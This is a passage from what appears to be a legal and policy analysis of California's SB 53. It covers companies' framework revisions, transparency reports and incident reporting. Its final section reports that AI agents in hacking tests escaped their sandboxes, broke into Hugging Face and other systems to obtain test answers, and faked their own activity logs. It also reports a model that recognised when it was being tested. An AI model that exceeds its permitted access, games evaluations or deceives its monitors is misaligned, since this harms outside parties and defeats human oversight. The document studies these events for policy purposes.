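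Meta's rule for high-risk models restricts external deployment, so by itself it does not stop the company from using such a model in-house. Under a more specific commitment in the METR draft, a company would run at least a light evaluation before giving new teams access to a model, giving the model new tools, or using it for significant internal operations.

### Revisions in 2026 and the reasons given

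Zhu compared successive versions of the documents commitment by commitment and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its trigger or how firmly it bound the company. The table shows the results for the five major developers whose revisions Zhu traced in 2026. The last column gives the number of changes whose existence and direction a reader could have learned from the company's own explanation.

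| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Identified by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February | 9 | 4 | 8 | 3 of 21 |
| Anthropic's voluntary policy, 24 February | 56 | 4 | 26 | 28 of 86 |
| Meta, 7 April | 11 | 13 | 57 | 27 of 81 |
| Google DeepMind, 17 April | 6 | 10 | 11 | 14 of 27 |
| xAI, 30 June | 24 | 10 | 10 | 0 of 44 |

These counts depend on judgment. AI models did much of the coding and the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The coders agreed well on which changes were material and on their direction, but much less on whether a company had announced them fully or only partly.

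xAI has the clearest problem under SB 53. Zhu found no changelog, post or other statement explaining its June revision, although SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing a justification ran out at the end of July. The changes were hard to dismiss as minor. In December, xAI had set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second was a very low bar, but both were promises that outsiders could in principle have tested. The June version replaced them with unspecified criteria for acceptable risk. If xAI published no justification anywhere else, it appears to have violated the act.

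Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind included changelogs in their revised documents, so their explanations appeared at the same time as the changes. Changelogs do not always justify the changes they list, however. Microsoft's entry about "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" gives a reason, but it doesn't mention that Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve, which matches SB 53's minimum. Meta's changelog, by contrast, states explicitly that the response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

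Anthropic's compliance framework commits the company to publishing a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. The changelog lists the original version and three revisions, dated 2 March, 8 June and 24 July, and gives a short reason for most of the changes. But Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts the framework, so readers can't check the changelog against them there. SB 53 does not require companies to keep old versions online. Anthropic does keep earlier versions of its voluntary policy available. It also published marked-up copies showing every change for versions 3.1 to 3.4, but not for version 3.0, the policy's largest revision.

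OpenAI has made a similar promise about changelogs, and Zhu's collection contains only one version of its Frontier Governance Framework. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks edits to companies' policy pages, recorded a change in September, but it affected only the formatting of the web page. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework until May, replacing it was arguably a material modification too. In its announcement on the day the new document appeared, OpenAI explained the document's purpose but did not list how the new commitments differed from the old ones.

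There is little sign so far that SB 53 has made revisions easier to follow. In the three revisions Zhu examined from before 2026 that came with an explanation, companies failed to fully identify 60% of the material changes. In the five from 2026, which include one by the South Korean company Naver, the figure was 67%. The samples are too small to show that the law made any difference, and one of the five was Anthropic's voluntary policy. Of the changes to existing commitments, 78% weakened them before 2026 and 72% did in 2026, so the figures also don't support the idea that companies weakened their promises faster once they became enforceable.

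Zhu argues that the law requires the wrong disclosure, because a justification explains why a framework changed but may not identify what changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form readers can check against the text.

### Redactions and what companies leave out

SB 53 allows redactions if a company describes them. OpenAI marked no redactions in its framework, while xAI reserved the right to redact what it publishes about its safety practices.

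Companies choose what goes into their published frameworks, so they have little need to redact them. OpenAI refers to an incident response plan but does not reproduce it, and xAI's biology and chemistry limit relied on an internal set of test questions. OpenAI also describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the complete framework for California but only a public summary of the one it maintains under the EU code. The duty to describe redactions does not appear to cover material that a company never put in the published document, or to require OpenAI to tell Californians what the European version adds.

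## Transparency reports published with new models

A framework describes how a company handles catastrophic risk in general, while a transparency report must show what the company did about one particular model. According to the legislative findings reproduced by AGORA, the Legislature wanted these reports because not all developers were disclosing enough, or doing so consistently. A comparison made before the law passed, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), also found uneven disclosure. It counted more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, rated the detail on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderate, and found nothing for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

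SB 53 requires developers to publish seven basic facts about each new frontier model. Large frontier developers must also summarize their work on catastrophic risk. The law sets no format or minimum length. It also doesn't prescribe any tests, so a company whose framework calls for few assessments has few to summarize.

### Checking two system cards against the act

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card*, dated 7 April 2026, is short enough, at eight pages, to compare with the act item by item.

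| What SB 53 requires | What xAI published | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | x.ai | Present |
| Way to contact the developer | A media address, offered for all inquiries | Present |
| Release date | No date, only a statement that the model is already publicly available | Absent |
| Languages | Five by name, plus "several dozen others" | Thin |
| Types of output | Text, and images through a separate tool | Present |
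| Intended uses | Research, writing, coding and other general assistance | Present |
| Restrictions on use | An acceptable use policy, and a warning against high-risk uses without human oversight | Present |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Biology, chemistry, hacking and loss of control, but no test on radiological or nuclear weapons | Thin |
| Results of those assessments | Scores on named tests, with brief conclusions | Present, with gaps |
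| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Unnamed evaluators tested an early version | Thin |
| Other steps under the framework | Refusal training and input filters, with nothing on who approved the release | Thin |

The missing release date is the clearest departure from the text of the act, but it is minor, and the gaps in the results matter more. xAI's framework at the time set two numerical conditions for deployment. Grok 4.20 met the one on honesty, lying 27% of the time on the MASK test against a limit of half. The other required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI wrote only that its input filter refuses "almost all" direct requests, so a reader cannot tell whether the model met that condition.

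xAI also misdescribed one of its own results. It wrote that Grok 4.20 did worse than humans on a test of difficult genetic cloning problems, but its table shows the model at 67% and the human baseline at 60%. The error makes the model look less capable in biology than it was. An honest mistake of this kind would probably not count as a prohibited false statement, because the act exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

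The conclusions are mostly comparative. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the challenges in a hacking benchmark, up from 43% for Grok 4. xAI reasoned that this did not exceed the current frontier and so did not substantially increase the risk. That may be a fair estimate of how much the model adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. xAI also published some unflattering figures. The model complied with 30% of requests in a test of explicitly malicious tasks, such as fraud and cybercrime. When the system prompt (instructions given to the model before the user's request) encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of cases, twice Grok 4's rate.

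Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, had much fuller documentation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the release date and explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes the intended uses, including coding, scientific research and financial analysis, and the main restrictions. Safeguards pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, and specialists can apply for wider access.

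The system card covers the items that only large developers must provide, including risk assessments and the involvement of an outside evaluator. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed it two days after the release in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which lists sections on biological threats, autonomy, cyber capabilities and safeguards, along with a report by METR on what Mythos 5.2 can do. The part on alignment risk updates an earlier assessment, so a reader needs the older document to follow the whole argument. Mowshowitz evidently did not find every assessment convincing, as he complained that readers were "being gaslit" about one of the autonomy risks.

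A company that splits the required information between a system card and other web pages may not comply with the act. The act calls for a single transparency report containing all the items, which can be part of a larger document, so a fact that appears only on a product page might not count. The Attorney General would be unlikely to sue over a list of languages on the wrong page, but a missing risk summary would be harder to excuse.

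### Timing, length and outside testers

The dates from 2026 show that outsiders can struggle to check whether a developer published its report by the time it deployed the model, as the act requires.

| Model | Date of the report | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 7 April | Seven weeks after a reported beta release |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Announced 8 April | Announced on the day of release |
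| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June | Same day as release |
| Grok 4.6 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 12 August, revised 17 August | Disputed |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | Published or updated 13 October | Not clear from Google's list |

The Grok 4.20 beta began on 17 February, according to the news article *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet*. xAI needed to have a report online in February if that date is right, the beta was open to the public, and the model was above the computing threshold.

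Sources conflict on whether Grok 4.6 was released with a model card. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for the model is dated 12 August, but on 13 August Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported that the model had shipped without one, as had the release before it. SpaceXAI's previous *Model Card* (2026), for Grok 4.5, is dated 14 July, with a revision date of 20 July. Forkast may have overlooked both documents, or SpaceXAI may have published them after the dates on their covers. The act sets a deadline for publication but doesn't require proof of when it happened. A 17 August revision of the Grok 4.6 card also corrected errors in the model's results on MASK and a hacking test.

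Google DeepMind's *Model cards* also makes publication dates hard to establish. It gives one date for each card, either when it was published or when it was last updated, so an update can replace the original date. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) itself gives only the month, February. The list has no separate entry for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Anthropic included in its November benchmark comparison. Google may still have published a report on that model, since the list may be out of date or another card may cover it.

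OpenAI's practice is harder to separate from the complaints about two of its releases, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, which a later section covers.

The cards vary widely in length. The one for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, and a LessWrong review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, puts their successors' card at more than 200. Grok 4.20's card has eight pages but could still satisfy a law that requires only summaries. A few more sentences would fix most of the card's weaknesses.

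Anthropic and Meta named outside testers, but xAI did not. Besides METR, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 credited the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, with contributing to a virology test. xAI's report on Grok 4.20 mentioned outside testing of refusals and an audit for deception and scheming, but gave neither the testers' names nor their findings. The act may not require names or findings, since it requires developers to report only the "extent" of evaluators' involvement.

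An outside evaluator's findings can tell readers something that a company's own scores would not. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* disclosed that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found that Muse Spark recognized it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Such a model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Meta later found that this awareness had affected behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, and none of those three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

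In its next report, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, Meta reported that before mitigations the model had reached its "high risk" threshold, though not for loss of control. Meta released the model after concluding that its mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Under a rule that Meta dropped from its framework in April, the pre-mitigation result alone would have ruled out external release.

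### What counts as a substantially modified model

A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the act does not define that phrase. One possible test is whether the company has trained the model further. The act's definition of a frontier model refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which suggests that modifying a model means changing its weights. Under that test, a company could give a model new tools, or loosen the filters around it, without publishing a new report.

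A test based on risk would fit the purpose of the reports better, because a model can become more dangerous without further training. Meta's practice is consistent with that approach. Muse Spark Contemplating builds on the existing Muse Spark model and coordinates several agents while it answers. Meta still assessed it for chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that the risk thresholds were unchanged. xAI also offered Grok 4.20 in a multi-agent mode, but tested only the single-agent version for dangerous capabilities.

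Large developers could argue that they get to decide when a modified model needs a new transparency report. SB 53 requires their frameworks to describe how they determine when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need one, and a company must follow the test it writes. But smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, and they don't have to write a framework. The phrase must therefore have some meaning that doesn't depend on a company's own definition, and the Attorney General could challenge a test that almost no modification would meet.

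Releases with new version numbers have caused few problems so far. Google DeepMind published a separate card for *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), which is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 5, an upgrade to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with the more capable Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This is a reasonable way to assess a similar model, as long as the company tests for ways the two might differ.

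Changes to safeguards are harder to classify. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic revised the model's system card and noted that the earlier version had described the initial form of one set of safeguards. It later announced an update to the model's biology safeguards that would substantially reduce false positives. If such an update also blocked fewer dangerous questions, the risk would rise even though the model had not changed.

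The act doesn't specify whether a company should compare a new version of a model with the version just before it or with the last version that had a report. If the company uses the version just before it, a model could change a great deal through small updates without ever requiring a new report.

### Previews and early access

Deployment means making a model available to "a third party", so giving even one customer access can count, unless the "primary purpose" of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. Early access to Fable 5 fits this exception well, because Anthropic reported that customers ran their own tests on the model before its release. Access to Mythos 5.2 does not fit, because organizations apply for it to do their own cybersecurity or biomedical work. Anthropic's system card covers both versions, so the company did not need the exception.

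The word "primary" in the exception suggests that what matters is what customers are mainly doing with the model. Customers who pay for a model and build products with it are using it, even if the company calls the release a preview and learns from how they use it. Almost every release produces feedback, so if that were enough to make a release an evaluation, the exception would cover nearly all of them.

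This argument predates the law. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its model card. Fortune reported that AI governance expert Kevin Bankston suggested either the safety testing was unfinished or Google was holding back results until the model reached all users. Google was then calling the model a preview, although people could already use it through two Google products. Under SB 53, waiting for general availability would be risky. Anthropic took the safer course in April 2026, when it published its *System Card* (2026) for a model it called Claude Mythos Preview.

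Staged releases raise the same issue. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* says the company would add the model to its consumer apps later. The duty to publish would have begun when the first outside customers got access.

### What a company may redact

A redaction must be "necessary" for one of the purposes the act lists, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. A company could justify withholding test details that would help someone make a weapon. It would have more trouble justifying withholding the test's overall result, because knowing that a model crossed a risk threshold would give an attacker little practical help. A company cannot redact information just because it is embarrassing or covered by a confidentiality agreement with an evaluator; one of the listed purposes must also apply.

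It is less clear whether leaving something out counts as redacting it. Under a narrow reading, a company must explain a redaction only when it removes text from a document it has already written, so xAI would not have to explain why it left out its evaluators' names. A broader reading would cover any required information that a company deliberately withholds, since otherwise a company could avoid explaining a redaction by never writing the information down. Even under the broader reading, a company could argue that the act requires only summaries, which always leave something out.

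## How California receives incident and risk reports

Anyone can read a company's framework and transparency reports. Critical safety incident reports and internal-use risk summaries go to Cal OES in confidence, so the public knows much less about how companies have met those duties.

### The portal

Both kinds of filing go through an online portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of Cal OES. Cal OES links to the portal from its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where it invites frontier developers and members of the public to submit reports confidentially. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director who heads Cal OES's Homeland Security division, told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the center had launched the portal, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*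 (2026). He did not say when it opened, so it is unclear whether developers could use it from 1 January, when their duties began.

The Governor of California (2026) describes the center as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence. That background suits reports about hacking, but SB 53 also covers biological and chemical weapons, which are outside a cybersecurity center's usual work. Cal OES can pass incident reports to other state agencies, and it would probably need to do so for incidents involving these weapons.

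### Filing an incident report

The act, as published by the California Legislature, requires the reporting form to cover four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description of what happened
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Cal OES could presumably ask for more than the law requires, such as the model's name or what the developer did in response. Members of the public may find it difficult to explain why an incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, because they usually can't tell whether a model is above the computing threshold.

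Under the act, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, although a California Assembly analysis of the bill described the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that one of its models has been falsifying logs to evade the company's monitoring, outside any test and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company must report this by 16 March, even if the model started falsifying logs in January. It must do so even if the model has hurt no one, because this kind of deception is the only type of critical safety incident that requires no harm.

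On 5 March, the company learns that the model has also gained control of equipment in a hospital and could kill patients. It has 24 hours from discovering this imminent danger to alert an appropriate authority, even if it discovered the incident days earlier. That authority could be the local police instead of Cal OES. If the company has already filed its report, it may send Cal OES an amended one with the new facts, but the act does not require this.

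The act makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one without stating whether an alert to the police replaces the report to Cal OES, so a careful company would send both. The act also does not define discovery, so a company that is still investigating could argue that it has not yet discovered a critical safety incident. New York's wording largely rules out that argument.

### Who reads the reports and who may see them

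Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers submit, but the act sets no deadline for the review. The act does not require the agency to investigate, reply to the person who filed the report or warn anyone, and it does not give the agency the power to order a developer to do anything.

Cal OES and the Attorney General must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity before sharing an incident report with other state bodies or the federal government. The permitted recipients do not include local governments, other states or the victims of an incident. If a developer reported that its model had broken into a city's water system, the act would not expressly authorize Cal OES to send the city the report, although Cal OES could presumably still warn the city.

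California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify any law that limits access to public records. The Legislature justified SB 53's exemption of these reports from public records requests by saying that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold a report describing an unfixed security flaw. It is a weaker reason a year after the flaw is fixed, but the exemption has no end date.

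The exemption applies to the reports themselves. It does not stop a developer from publishing its own account of an incident, and the act does not forbid Cal OES from announcing how many reports it has received.

### Internal-use risk summaries

An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publicly disclose their risk assessments of internally used models. Late amendments replaced that requirement with confidential summaries for Cal OES, according to a California Legislature analysis.

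A company can file less often than the default of every three months without Cal OES's approval, but its schedule must be "reasonable", a word the act does not define. A company that files once a year could argue that the act requires it to review its framework only once a year. Filing once every three years would be much harder to defend.

The act does not specify what a summary must contain. It requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that made no assessment during the period could argue that it had nothing to send. A company that never made one could still violate the act, because it must describe in its framework how it assesses this risk and then follow that framework.

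The confidentiality rules are stricter for these summaries than for incident reports. The act limits which Cal OES staff may read "any reports related to internal use", a phrase that may also cover incident reports about internal use. The provision that allows Cal OES to share incident reports with other parts of government doesn't mention the summaries. The act therefore doesn't expressly allow Cal OES to share them even with the Attorney General, who is the only one who can sue a company for failing to send one.

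No information about actual filings is public. If the first three-month period began on 1 January 2026, a company on the default schedule should have sent its third summary by about 1 October. At that rate, the five to eight companies that Brookings estimated the law covers would have sent 15 to 24 summaries in total. Cal OES has not disclosed how many it has received, from whom, or whether any company chose another schedule. In August, Snow told legislators only that Cal OES "can receive" quarterly summaries and that they would help the center identify patterns of risk that attackers might exploit.

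California has no list of the companies the law covers, so if a company has sent nothing, Cal OES may not be able to tell whether the company is breaking the law or is not a large frontier developer.

### What Cal OES has disclosed about its work

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. He replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents, and that OpenAI's incident, the Hugging Face hack, had not met SB 53's threshold. He did not give a number of reports or say that there were none. Cal OES had still not published a count by early December.

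Cal OES has not published rules for sorting reports by urgency or seriousness. More than seven months after the reporting duty took effect, Snow testified that the center was still establishing standard operating procedures to set out the state's response options and bring in the right agencies. The center had briefed developers on their reporting obligations after the summer's incidents and had more meetings scheduled. In November, Singer and colleagues listed triage of AI incident information as one of the design choices facing California.

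Few staff are planned for this work. The Governor's 2026–27 budget proposal included two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to set up both reporting channels, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Cal OES was to have 1,914 positions in total. The proposal also included three positions and $668,000 for the agency to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations under another new law. The state's Department of Justice, headed by the Attorney General, was to get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year for its own work on SB 53.

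These figures were requests, and in March the committee's staff recommended leaving both undecided. The administration told the committee that cost estimates made while SB 53 was moving through the Legislature had left out Cal OES's costs because of late amendments to the bill. The requested money was for a budget year that started in July, six months after Cal OES's duties began.

Two people could read a few dozen summaries a year, but checking the claims would take specialist knowledge of how companies train and test models, and probably information that the companies don't have to provide. Cal OES has hired at least one person with relevant expertise, Michael Chen, who worked on the report by Singer and colleagues while at the University of Oxford. The report does not give his role at the agency, and Cal OES has not published a list of the staff assigned to SB 53.

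### Reporting under a federal standard instead

Developers may follow a federal incident reporting standard instead of California's only if Cal OES adopts a regulation designating it. The act requires the standard both to be at least substantially equivalent to California's and to be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, although Morrison Foerster (2025) presented these conditions as alternatives in a summary of the law.

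A developer that has declared it will use the federal standard can later withdraw the declaration. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions.

The federal standard does not have to require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving incident reports directly from companies that switch to it. Cal OES would then depend on federal agencies to share what they receive. The developers would still have to send California their internal-use risk summaries, because those fall under a different section of the act.

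In return, California could enforce a federal standard against a developer that had chosen to follow it, even one the federal government might not enforce, such as voluntary guidance.

There is no public sign that Cal OES has designated a federal standard, and there may not yet be one that qualifies. Snow told legislators in August that the federal government had not yet provided a nationwide framework for catastrophic AI risk.

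### The yearly report

Cal OES's first report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The register shows no report filed so far. It has a column for links to filed reports, so the public should be able to read this one.

The report will cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it may omit an incident reported by a member of the public if the agency decides not to review it. The act does not require the report to cover summaries of risks from internal use, so the public may never even learn how many companies sent them.

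Cal OES must also anonymize and aggregate the information, which is hard to do with so few companies. If only one incident occurred in 2026, almost any useful detail could identify the developer, especially if the press had already covered the event. Cal OES may therefore publish little more than the number of incidents. A report of zero incidents could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious events fell outside the definition, or that companies failed to report them.

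### Whether the filings will be useful

Soon after SB 53 passed, Reason Foundation warned that the reporting duties could become a formality. It objected that large developers would have to file summaries every quarter even when nothing had changed, and predicted "bureaucratic sludge" unless Cal OES analyzed the information and shared it in ways that improved regulators' understanding of the risks. The concern about analysis and sharing is stronger than the objection to the quarterly schedule. A company with little to report can choose a longer interval, but Cal OES appears to have few people to analyze the summaries and no express authority to share them.

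Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Regulating AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know about the risks, so that lawmakers can write better rules. Under this argument, even a routine filing has some value, because a series of them could show how a company's use of its own models is changing. But they write that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

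The state has learned more from companies' voluntary disclosures than from anything it is known to have received under SB 53. Snow acknowledged that the summer's AI incidents became public through voluntary disclosure, not a legal reporting duty. Bauer-Kahan told him that what the companies had published was probably more helpful than what the state would get under the act.

Lawmakers are also planning new AI legislation before the first yearly report comes out. At an oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan promised a comprehensive package of AI bills for the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Three weeks later, California's governor released recommendations that included wider incident reporting. The state agency that wrote them had consulted Cal OES, so confidential filings may have influenced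 the proposals, but the public has no way to tell.

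## The 2026 AI incidents that California's reporting duty did not cover

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. Cal OES believed SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The act requires frontier developers to report only critical safety incidents, and most of its definition of that term applies only if someone is hurt.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

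The text of the act, as AGORA reproduces it, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

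Under California's act, theft of model weights or loss of control is reportable only if it injures someone, though a single injury of any severity is enough. A foreign government could therefore steal the weights of the world's most capable model without causing a reportable incident, as long as nobody got hurt. The act does not define loss of control. The threshold for catastrophic harm is far higher, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read it as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

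The bill's reporting duty was originally broader. A 2025 press release from the California State Senate gave major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples of what developers would have to report. Later amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the California Legislature.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

For an internal test of its models' hacking ability, OpenAI switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet, reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the test's answers, and broke into its systems to get them, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

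Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July. But an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group.

Mission Local reported that around 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had improvised to communicate with each other, and that 700 joined the attack. The California State Assembly's background paper for the August hearing cited a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

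The internal model had first exploited a flaw in the test's supporting systems on 26 May, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

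The public first learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and later brought in outside reviewers, including METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. The reviewers' report in late August added that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

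### Applying the definition to the break-in

All four kinds of critical safety incident require a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI noted that public data does not confirm whether the internal model exceeded that threshold. OpenAI had nothing to report unless at least one of the models involved did, and even then, whether it had to report depends on what happened.

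The agents sought test answers, not a frontier model's weights, so the provision on stolen weights does not apply. Many people would call the episode a loss of control, but no injuries have been reported.

The agents arguably carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the act's list of catastrophic conduct. But the harm was too small for the provision on catastrophic harm to apply.

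The remaining provision covers deception and requires no injury. In July, Arnold and Llerena found every part of it uncertain and doubted that the incident met them all, partly because public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs strengthen the case for deception because they gave OpenAI a false record of its agents' actions. But the act covers only deception meant to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and OpenAI could still argue that the agents had another purpose, such as fooling an automated grader.

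The incident happened during a test, but the law's exclusion for evaluations may not cover it. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the deception provision, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The company could respond that hackers routinely cover their tracks, so a hacking test with the filters off is likely to lead a model to do the same. That argument would be stronger if the agents had falsified records only inside the simulated targets, and not the records OpenAI used to monitor them.

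The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena reasoned that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the potential consequences of its actions, and that a break-in with limited losses is far less serious than mass injury or $1 billion in damage.

Several AI safety experts, however, told Fortune that the hack appeared to put OpenAI's models at the "critical" risk level, the highest in the company's safety policies. An incident can also reveal a greater risk of catastrophe without coming close to causing one. But under the act, the manner of the deception must demonstrate the increased risk, so skilled hacking might not be enough unless the faked logs helped make it dangerous, for example by delaying OpenAI's response.

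Based on the facts public by late August, OpenAI arguably had a duty to report the incident, but the Attorney General would have trouble proving it. Under the provision, a company must also judge what an incident reveals about catastrophic risk before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because reports are meant to produce that information.

### What Cal OES told legislators

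At the Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript published by CalMatters.

Snow did not say which part of the definition the incident failed to meet. He presented the conclusion as something Bauer-Kahan had already mentioned, and she had been talking about the thresholds for catastrophic harm. Neither of them mentioned deception in that exchange. The Assembly's background paper also left out deception, describing the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The hearing took place before the outside reviewers published their finding about the faked logs. Snow's answer is therefore weak evidence that Cal OES had considered the deception provision and decided it did not apply.

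A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible, because large companies routinely deal with phishing and minor intrusions, and reports about them would make the important ones harder to find. But this incident was not routine. Snow told legislators that the summer's incidents were the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously breaking into the live systems of uninvolved parties.

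Bauer-Kahan said that, as she read it, the law left "gaping holes", because a cyberattack could be very significant without causing $1 billion in damage. She asked Snow whether the law gave the state enough information to deal with such threats. He replied that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the Legislature if they needed to change.

OpenAI did not tell the committees whether it thought the incident was reportable. John Lindsay, who works on security engagement at the company, testified that terms such as loss of control have both technical and legal meanings, and that he could not classify the incident categorically while the investigation was unfinished. SB 53 does not let a company wait for its investigation to finish before reporting. If the facts known in July made the incident reportable, the 15-day deadline passed by 5 August at the latest, counting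 from the day OpenAI disclosed its role.

### Other incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the hearing that the company reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations. The test instructions said Claude had no internet access, but an outside evaluator had left a connection open. The organizations had names similar to those of the test's fictional targets.

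Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July. Guru described no injuries and no attempt to deceive the company, so Anthropic had even less reason than OpenAI to report them under SB 53. She also said one of the models involved was not a frontier model, so the duty would not have applied to it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and that none of the three companies' incidents triggered SB 53.

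More cases involving OpenAI also came to light:

- In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.
- Also in May, its agents hijacked a German website, according to reporting by Reuters that Mission Local cited.
- In June, there was a breach of an Australian government health portal, which LawAI discusses alongside the RubyGems incident.
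- On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.
- During the Hugging Face incident, its agents also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account on another service.

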